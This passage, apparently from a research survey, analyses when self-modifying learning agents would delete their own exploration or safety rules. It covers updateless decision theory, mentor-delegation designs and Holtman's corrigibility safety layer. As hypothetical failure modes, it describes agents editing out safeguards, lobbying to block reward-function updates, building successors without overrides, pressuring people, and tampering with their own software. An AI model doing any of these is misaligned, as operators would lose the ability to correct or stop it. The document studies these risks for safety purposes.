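*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points to a similar weakness in current systems that choose changes to the learner based on limited evidence, such as coding agents that edit a program until it passes the visible tests. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent may keep performing well in the short term while making itself harder to correct, if it can change what it can represent, how it updates, or which edits it accepts. An agent that deletes its exploration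 fits this description, because its reward rises at first while it gathers less evidence that could correct its mistakes.

### When an agent can trust its later decisions

A more general approach is to ask when an agent has any reason to change its later decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a predecessor trusts its successor if it would not prefer to modify the successor, even if it could. They note that a desirable property will rarely persist on its own, because the argument for it relies on other properties that must persist too. For example, if an agent keeps exploring because it can recognise the value of exploration, it must also keep the ability to recognise that value.

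Their theorems concern updateless decision theory, which judges actions by the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. An agent that updates its beliefs on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

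Wei Dai, who introduced the theory, gave two versions of it. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while one using UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately and so can coordinate poorly with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent will press red if it believes there is less than a one in three chance that it presses green on the other occasion. It might then want to switch to UDT 1.1.

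Demski and colleagues compare self-modification with ordinary behaviour by pairing each self-modifying action with a pretence that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron could also make the same movements without changing its circuits. The *effective policy* replaces every self-modification with its pretence and directly includes the changes to the policy that the self-modification would have made, so the robot behaves as if it had rewired itself.

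If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, a self-modifying policy earns the same reward as its effective policy. UDT 1.1 can choose the effective policy directly, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles every response in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent has to do new thinking as it goes. They want a theorem that respects Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, that an agent may be unable to predict what its successor will do and must trust it for more general reasons.

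### The proof for UDT 1.0

Their main theorem gives such a result for UDT 1.0, under five assumptions.

- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying a response is worth as much as pretending to modify it, if the agent would give the modified response anyway.
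- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best pair of a present and a later response. If the agent knows only that it will give the later response from this pair, it must expect at least as much as if it knew which response that was.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that its best later response, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, although it may not know which action this will produce.

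Suppose the agent can either do a job worth 1 point today or spend a moment editing its code and earn 0.99. Tomorrow it can take a familiar option worth 0.6 or try an unfamiliar one worth 0.8, including the value of what it would learn. The edit, m, would force it to take the familiar option, b, tomorrow. Let V be the agent's expected utility, m̂ pretending to edit, a any action today that is not an edit, and b′ any response tomorrow. The proof compares making the edit with leaving the code unchanged.

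1. V(m) = V(m̂, b), by fine-grained fairness. Both are worth 0.99 + 0.6 = 1.59.
2. V(m̂, b) ≤ max_a V(a, b), because the pretence is only one of the actions available today. Doing the job instead raises the value to 1.6.
3. max_a V(a, b) ≤ max_{a, b′} V(a, b′), because the familiar option is only one of tomorrow's responses. The best pair is the job and the trial, worth 1.8.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least 1.8 even if it knows only that tomorrow's response will come from the best pair.
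5. By action coordination, this is the response that it would choose tomorrow by considering that decision alone.
6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose in this way. The condition adds nothing, and what remains is max_a V(a), the value of the best action today that leaves the code alone.

So neither this edit nor any other that the assumptions allow is worth more than leaving the code alone. To reach this conclusion, the agent needs to know only how it will choose tomorrow's action, not which action it will be.

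In this example the agent keeps the trial because it considers it the best action. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will keep an exploration step that overrides its best action. Suppose the trial is worth only 0.2, and the exploration step makes the agent choose it with probability 0.1. Leaving the code alone is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.56, while the edit is still worth 1.59, so the agent prefers the edit. The last step of the proof fails here because the agent knows that it may not choose the best response tomorrow. The theorem agrees with Appel on this point.

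Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent may still replace one response with another that is equally good, so the theorem establishes reflective consistency but not stability.

Demski and colleagues present their proofs as preliminary sketches and point out two weaknesses. First, the agent needs reliable expectations about its own expectations, and the known method of providing these without contradiction is not computationally feasible. Second, faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

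An updateless agent also needs a reason to act on the results of its trials. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the coin puzzle in which the coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it saw, the agent should pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row the chance is 11/12, so it should refuse. But if the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay. Updateless agents therefore learn from evidence in some problems and deliberately ignore it in others. Nobody yet knows how to get this behaviour from an agent with limited computing power. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and if its computing power is limited, those beliefs may be almost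 arbitrary.

### Changes that an agent can never finish evaluating

The theorem allows only changes to a single response, but deleting an exploration rule changes an unlimited number of them. Demski and colleagues think one could relax this restriction considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because it cannot observe all the consequences in finite time. This is true whether the change alters infinitely many responses directly or starts an endless chain of further changes.

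A temporary test would not solve the problem. Suppose exploration lowers an agent's score by 0.02 points per step and has a one in 10,000 chance at each step of revealing an improvement worth 0.1 points on every later step. On average, the agent loses 200 points before the discovery, recovers them within the next 2,000 steps, and comes out ahead after that. If it tests exploration by switching it off for 100 steps and on for another 100, it has a 99% chance of discovering nothing, in which case it would measure only a loss of 2 points.

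A longer test would help in this example because the agent knows roughly how long a discovery takes. In general it does not know this, and the most important discovery may still come after any finite test ends. A permanent deletion also prevents the agent from repeating the comparison. The agent therefore has to reason about the deletion in advance, using beliefs it may not have tested.

### Agents that test what they are promised

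The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace some of the theorem's assumptions with learning. It first shows that errors in the agent's faith in its later choices do not grow as they pass through the proof. Suppose the agent in the example above undervalues its own choice tomorrow by 0.1, so it values leaving its code alone at 1.7 instead of 1.8. An edit that forces the trial is worth 0.99 + 0.8 = 1.79, so the agent prefers the edit by 0.09. This preference can never exceed the original error of 0.1, so it will disappear if learning reduces such errors to zero.

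For learning, the note uses Oesterheld and colleagues' *boundedly rational inductive agents* (BRIAs), which test hypotheses by holding auctions. A BRIA may keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the hypothesis's record in tests, the total of reward received minus reward promised, falls without limit. The agent's own estimates must also not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

Oesterheld and colleagues use bets on remote binary digits of π to show how the conditions work together. One option pays the value of such a digit, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount, such as 0.4. Suppose no computation within the agent's limits predicts the digits better than chance. A hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. In tests it earns 0.5 on average, so its record improves by an average of 0.01 per test. The agent therefore cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis,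 and the agent's estimate must eventually reach 0.49. Since the agent's estimates may not exceed its rewards on average, it must also earn that much, which it can do only by choosing the digit in most rounds. Repeating the argument with promises closer to 0.5, such as 0.499, shows that the agent's average reward must approach 0.5.

The theory does not require the agent to know the answer to every mathematical question or to assign rewards to options it does not take. It can therefore handle problems that a perfectly informed agent could not. In one, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. If an agent knew both values and took the better option, its choice would make that knowledge false. A BRIA finds that the second option pays 0 whenever it takes it, and learns to choose the first. The theory also allows, but does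 not guarantee, that two BRIAs learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though each considers only the current round's reward.

A BRIA needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount is not enough, except in trivial cases. A BRIA can therefore never include a copy of itself among those hypotheses, and has to evaluate its own decision rule in some other way.

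### A commitment to keep exploring

The working note applies these agents to pairs of responses, one for the present and one for a later situation. Each pair has one hypothesis that recommends it and promises slightly less than the pair's true average reward. A made-up example with two actions at each point shows why an agent might still want to modify itself.

| | Later action C | Later action D |
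|---|---|---|
| Present action A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Present action B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An agent that has settled on A and C earns 0.5 and would earn less if it changed either action alone. It would earn 0.8 with an edit that looks like B from outside and forces D later, so it prefers the edit. This is the same coordination failure as with the red and green buttons.

The note proposes two ways to handle such cases without assuming that the two responses are independent. One is to limit the guarantee to problems in which the agent's present action is the best choice whichever action follows. The problem in the table does not meet this condition, because A goes better with C and B goes better with D. Even when a problem does meet it, the agent may miss the best available result.

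The other way is for the agent to commit itself to exploration. It must try every pair infinitely often, but the share of rounds in which it explores must fall to zero. For example, it could explore only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In the first million rounds it would explore 1,000 times, or 0.1% of the time, and could try each of the four pairs 250 times.

The agent can learn what an edit would earn without making it. Under fine-grained fairness, the edit that looks like B and forces D earns the same as choosing B and then D. The agent's trials therefore include every combination an edit could produce, without any irreversible change to its code. Once it has learned that B and D earn 0.8, it chooses them itself, and no edit can do better. The note proves that the agent's preference for modifying itself, averaged over all rounds so far, falls to zero. The proof doesn't assume which pair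 is best or by how much.

In this setting, exploration gives the agent a reason to trust itself, much as Demski suggested. But the proof assumes the commitment to explore and does not show that the agent would choose to keep it. A modification in the note can change only one response. Cancelling the commitment would change the agent's behaviour in infinitely many rounds, so the theorem does not cover the deletion that Appel predicts.

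The average can also hide large preferences for an edit in the exploratory rounds, where the proof allows a preference as large as the reward the agent gives up by exploring. In the table this can be 0.6, the difference between the best pair and the worst. Over a million rounds, 1,000 such preferences add at most 0.0006 to the average, but an agent able to delete its exploration permanently would need to act on only one of them to do so.

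The note also assumes that the agent and its successor rely on the same logical inductor. If the successor had its own, the predecessor would have to judge it by a different set of probabilities, and the proof would need revision. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski is now studying the related question of when one inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI.

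Finally, the note assumes that each pair of responses has a stable average reward, however often the agent has tried the others. This assumption rules out every trap. Against grim trigger, for example, cooperation yields 3 points per round before the agent's first defection and nothing afterwards, so it has no stable average for the agent to learn. A commitment to try every combination infinitely often would make the agent defect and permanently lose the other player's cooperation. In an environment where some combination destroys the agent, the same commitment would make the agent try it, as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

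## Ways to explore without giving up the future

An agent that has to try everything itself will eventually try something that can destroy it, so designers have looked for ways to gain the same knowledge at less risk. The agent can let someone else choose the risky actions, restrict itself to trials it can undo, run its trials somewhere harmless, or plan all its exploration in advance. Any of these safeguards can fail, and an agent that can edit its own code may also have a reason to remove them.

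### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, then proposed an agent, Mentee, with a more modest aim. On most steps, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. It leaves all exploratory choices to a mentor, such as a human operator, who chooses the action on the remaining steps.

Mentee starts with a list of possible environments and a list of policies the mentor might be following, and gives each a probability. The *information gain* from a stretch of mentoring measures, in bits, how much it changes these probabilities. At each step, Mentee defers to the mentor with probability

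β = Σ_m Σ_{k<m} 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) V_{m,k}),

where V_{m,k} is the information gain that Mentee expected k steps ago from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant set by the designers. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 1 bit from a single mentored step adds 5 percentage points to β. The formula includes recent values so that a long stretch of mentoring has a real chance of running to its end.

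Cohen and colleagues prove that β falls to zero with probability 1. This happens because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn. If it began with 1,024 equally likely combinations of environment and mentor, its uncertainty would be 10 bits, and it could expect at most 100 stretches of mentoring that taught it 0.1 bits each. They also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Once it has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can predict how much the mentor would earn, and it changes its behaviour if its own choices earn less. Both proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's real policy are on Mentee's lists.

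In the simulated grid with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. The mentor's random moves became a drawback once Mentee had found a reward dispenser, because they led Mentee away and it was slow to return.

Mentee explores safely, but it can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring if it wrongly expects a high reward from something the mentor has never done. Like asymptotic optimality, the comparison with the mentor starts from wherever Mentee has ended up, even if that is a trap.

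The deferral rule measures information in bits rather than reward, so Mentee may defer when it has nothing useful to learn. Suppose it earns 0.75 per step at a dispenser, knows that no other cell gives more reward, and loses two steps' reward each time the mentor leads it away. If it still defers on 5% of steps, it loses 0.075 per step on average. An agent that foresaw this loss would delete the rule, but Mentee plans as if it will never defer again, so it does not foresee the loss.

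### An advisor that only has to be sane

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives an agent a similar helper, called an advisor. The agent uses a variant of Thompson sampling, and a separate procedure decides which actions to delegate. Kosoy proves an upper bound on the regret of an agent that gets only one run in an environment that may contain traps. Most earlier bounds assume either that the agent is regularly reset or that there are no traps.

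How good the advisor must be depends on the version. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier design, the agent also has to learn the reward function from the advisor, who must be more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lets the agent observe its rewards, so the advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of making a good choice. An action is catastrophic if the share of value it loses does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient. Missing one round's reward reduces the total by 1% at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999, but a trap that ends all reward removes nearly all of the total at both values.

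The agent can outperform such an advisor. Suppose the advisor picks at random among ten safe actions in each state, one of which is best. The agent sees the best action in a state after ten delegations there on average, and can then take it every time. Cohen and colleagues explain that Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor do so there, which keeps it out of traps that the advisor avoids. But the agent must then learn about every state separately, so a thousand states would require about 10,000 delegations in this example. Kosoy's proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designers must set the agent's parameters for a particular discount factor in advance.

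*Musings on Exploration* also recommends delegation as a way to rescue an agent with a dogmatic prior. The earlier agent stays in a room for a reward of 0.2 per step because it expects hell outside with probability 10/11 and a reward of 1 forever with probability 1/11. Suppose it also believes that the advisor knows what is outside, leaves half of the time if outside is safe, and otherwise stays. Delegating one step is then worth a discounted average of at least 21/22 × 0.2 + 1/22 × 1 ≈ 0.236. This is more than the 0.2 from staying, so the agent would want to keep the option of delegating.

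If the agent thought that the advisor would leave half the time regardless of what was outside, delegating would be worth only 0.145, and the agent would delete the rule. The agent must therefore share the assumption in the designers' proof that the advisor has good judgement.

Kosoy argues that delegation also helps against hypotheses that predict correctly until a critical moment, because the agent can delegate at exactly that moment.

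### How often an agent must ask for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how little help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe. In the paper's model, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all the rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only what a mentor would do in the situations it asks about.

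The agent has to apply this advice to new situations. The paper represents each situation as a point in a space of n dimensions and assumes *local generalization*, which means that if the agent does at one point what the mentor would do at another, the risk changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two points. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably need the same response.

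Even with this assumption, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with an independently chosen safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

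The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent runs such an algorithm and asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. The algorithm makes few mistakes, and each mistake adds little risk because it occurs close to a known case. As runs get longer, both the total added risk and the rate of asking approach zero.

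*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no restarts. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret grows in every later round, a loss that Mentee's theorem would not include.

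They prove that over T rounds, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would ask questions in about 3% of a million rounds if n is 1, and in about 53% if n is 10. Real situations may need far more than ten dimensions, and the paper says the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent must also be able to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is an unsolved problem. Because it learns only from the mentor, it has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor.

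In these models, asking the mentor a question doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so an agent that trusts the mentor's advice has no reason to stop asking. If each question caused a delay, the agent would have to weigh the delay against the risk of not asking.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask for help but can decline to act, and that starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. The agent can learn cautiously from there. But if every situation it meets is far from the familiar ones, it has no safe way to begin, and no algorithm can make its average regret shrink to zero.

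### Handing over control when something is new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the danger, which Mentee leaves open, that an agent may destroy itself while it is not exploring. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new.

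The agent hands the next step to a mentor if the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this, even if the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 forever.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that slowly lengthen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, from all but a vanishing share of steps, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor. But the random handovers take a long time to become rare. With γ = 0.9 and the schedule in their theorem, a mentor is still in control on about 19% of steps after a million steps, and on 3% after a billion.

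Their safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for a fixed constant C, the agent's own choices never cause the event before a mentor has. This works because the agent assigns some probability to environments in which the event brings −L forever, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit doubles the L required, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger.

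In the earlier example, a program has an unfamiliar command that rewrites its code. Another program can easily check whether the command has been run, so if L is large enough, the agent will not be the first to run it. But the theorem applies to useful novelties as well as harmful ones, so the agent also cannot be the first to achieve something that requires more skill than its mentors have. The ideal form of the design is also impossible to compute.

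The agent plans as if it will never hand over control, so it sees no gain in deleting the override. However, Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the override, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Their theorem would rule this out if a short program could recognise when the agent is building a successor. That is plausible if the agent copies a file, but much less so if it persuades an engineer to write a similar agent.

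### Trying only what can be undone

An agent without a mentor can limit itself to actions that will probably let it return to its current state, as in a 2012 design by Moldovan and Abbeel that Cohen and colleagues cite. That probability has to be very high, because small risks add up. If each action has a 99% chance of being reversible, the chance that 100 actions are all reversible is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a probability of 99.99% for each action.

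The agent also has to know what it can reverse. As Plaut and colleagues describe, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 to learn this from the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the agent's records, the agent infers that it cannot return from the second to the first. For example, a vase is whole before it breaks and never afterwards. The method has no formal guarantee on regret, and the records contain nothing about states the agent has not yet reached.

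A return is also incomplete if something else remembers the trial, as a grim trigger opponent does.

Self-modification also makes it harder to test whether a change is reversible. Normally, an agent can return to an earlier state if some sequence of actions leads back to it. But once the agent has changed its policy, the new policy determines its actions, and if that policy doesn't explore, the agent may never go back. A test of reversibility therefore has to check that a path back exists and that the agent would take it under the new policy.

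A mechanism that the agent can't tamper with, such as a timer that regularly restores the original program, can make a self-modification reversible. The timer restores only the program, not any files the agent deleted in the meantime. An agent that deliberately deleted its ability to explore would do so again soon after each restoration.

The designers could instead give the agent its own reason to preserve its options. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a simulated agent that runs a car factory and earns reward for petrol cars. The agent lets the equipment for electric cars break down because its current reward function gives it no reason to do the maintenance. With a penalty of 10,000 for losing the ability to make electric cars, it maintains the equipment. A similar penalty might protect the ability to explore, if the designers could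 measure that ability. An agent that protects its goal would also protect the penalty, because the penalty is part of that goal.

Holtman also expects such penalties to encourage the agent to build only sub-agents that it can easily stop or redirect, though this is unproved. In some competitive situations, an agent wins by building a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

Whether an agent would keep a rule against irreversible actions depends on how widely the rule applies. If it only filters random trials, it removes some of the most harmful ones, so the agent has less reason to delete exploration. If it covers every action, it also blocks irreversible actions that lead to a much better state, and an agent that expects to gain from such an action would delete the rule.

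### Exploring somewhere else

Designers can train an agent in a simulation, where a fatal mistake does no lasting harm, and then copy what it learned into a real machine. Holtman notes that random exploration is routine during such training, and that engineers often disable further learning afterwards for safety, efficiency or regulatory reasons. The real machine then does not explore, by design. This is reasonable if the simulation covered everything the machine will face, but Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably encounter situations the simulation did not cover.

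A simulation of self-modification can be unusually accurate, because the agent can run an exact copy of its own program. It could try each unfamiliar command on the copy and see whether the copy still explores. With ε = 0.1, an intact copy has a 99% chance of exploring at least once within 44 steps, so a copy that doesn't explore in that time has probably lost the ability. The test would miss a change that takes effect later or depends on something outside the simulation.

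When an exact copy is impossible, a smaller experiment may be enough, as with small nuclear tests. The agent then has to trust its theory about how the small experiment relates to the large one. Kosoy's objection that some dangerous experiments have no safe substitute still applies.

An agent may also learn from simulated smaller versions of itself, as a commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested for logical inductors. Suppose the nth agent in a series of ever larger agents explores with probability 1/n. The first thousand agents then explore about 7.5 times in total on average, but the thousandth has only a 0.1% chance of exploring.

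The lesson applies to a larger agent only if the environment treats both agents alike, but a predictor may be able to foresee a small agent's choices and not a large one's. The arrangement also gives each agent a reason to leave exploration to the others. The thousandth agent's exploration mainly benefits larger agents, so if the thousandth agent cares only about its own reward, it should keep its simulations and delete its exploration step. If every agent in the series did this, the simulations would contain no exploration to learn from.

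### Planning exploration as part of the policy

An agent can compare whole policies, including when each one explores, and choose the one with the highest expected value, instead of adding exploration to a finished policy. A Bayes-optimal agent does this, so it counts the effect of each trial on its later decisions. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a policy with one deliberate trial was worth 61.43, and a policy that never explored was worth 60. If an unfamiliar command had a 1% chance of removing the agent's ability to make this trial, the agent would count that as a loss of about 0.014 and run the command only if it expected to gain more than that.

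According to its own beliefs, this agent cannot gain by changing how it explores, but a dogmatic prior can still stop it from exploring at all.

The main obstacle is computation. To plan exactly, the agent must consider every possible sequence of actions and observations. With A actions and O possible observations, there are (A × O)^m sequences of m steps. For four actions and two observations, there are 262,144 sequences of six steps and about 5 × 10^39 sequences of 44 steps, the length that covers 99% of the discounted future at γ = 0.9.

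Practical planners therefore sample some of the sequences and stop early. In the grid experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the agents looked only six steps ahead and used 1,200 samples, although at their discount factor of 0.99 it takes 458 steps to cover 99% of the discounted future. Planning only six steps ahead leaves out most of the value of information. For example, at that discount factor, a trial that loses 0.5 now and gains 0.05 on every later step has a total discounted value of about 4.45, but over six steps it looks like a loss of about 0.26.

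Ebtekar and Cohen see such short horizons as one reason to add exploration. But an agent that judges the added trials over its short horizon will count them as a loss, so it will again have an incentive to delete them.

### What random exploration does to a safety guarantee

Designers who do add random exploration need to know how it affects the agent's other safeguards. Holtman analysed this for an agent whose operators can replace its reward function through an input terminal. Such an agent normally has a reason to interfere with the replacement. In the simulated car factory, its reward for a petrol car is twice that for an electric one, until the public decides to penalise petrol cars. Without a safeguard, the agent diverts resources to lobbying to delay the change, and if the lobbying is effective enough, the change never happens.

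Holtman's safety layer compensates the agent for exactly the value it would lose through an update, and the simulated agent with this layer never lobbies. Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals.

Holtman then adds exploration. With a probability that typically falls over time, the agent picks an action at random from everything it can do. Each property states that two agents would choose the same actions. Versions of both properties still hold if the two agents use the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers, because they then make the same random choices at the same steps.

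The random actions can still be harmful. Lobbying is one of three possible actions in the car factory. If the agent acted at random on 3% of its steps, it would lobby on 1% of all steps and have a 22% chance of lobbying at least once in 25 steps. It would keep both properties but would not meet Holtman's definition of a perfectly safe agent in that world, which requires that it never lobby. Holtman acknowledges that safe exploration by machines in the real world is still largely an open problem.

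In a more detailed design, Holtman places the agent's computer in a separate building, surrounded by a five-metre zone with sensors. If anything enters the zone, the agent receives a penalty and stops exploring at random. This keeps the agent from sending random commands to a robot that is already beside the computer, but an earlier random command could have sent the robot there.

Holtman also describes a penalty in the reward function for being too uncertain about future production, which would give the agent an incentive to learn without random actions. Because the penalty is part of the agent's goal, the agent would be less likely to delete it than a separate exploration step. But the agent could also reduce its uncertainty by making its surroundings more predictable, and Holtman warns that it might pressure people to behave predictably. If it did, the operators could adjust the penalty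 through the terminal.

Like Q-learning, Holtman's agent does not count the reward it will lose through later random actions, so it has no incentive to delete or protect its exploration step. The proofs also assume that no action can alter the agent's program. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, the agent sends a robot painted with pink polka dots into the computer building after wrongly predicting the result. The robot tampers with the computer and corrupts the software, and the agent loses its indifference to the terminal.
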